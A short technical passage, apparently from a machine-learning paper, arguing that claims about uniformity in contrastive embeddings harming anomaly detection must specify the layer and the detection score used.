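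A claim that uniformity harms detection must also specify the layer, because the same network can have uniform outputs and compact backbone features. The evidence for harm is strongest when density and nearest-neighbour scores that ignore labels are applied to the normalised output used by the contrastive loss. This evidence doesn't by itself show harm when detection uses the Mahalanobis distance with class labels, backbone features or embedding length.
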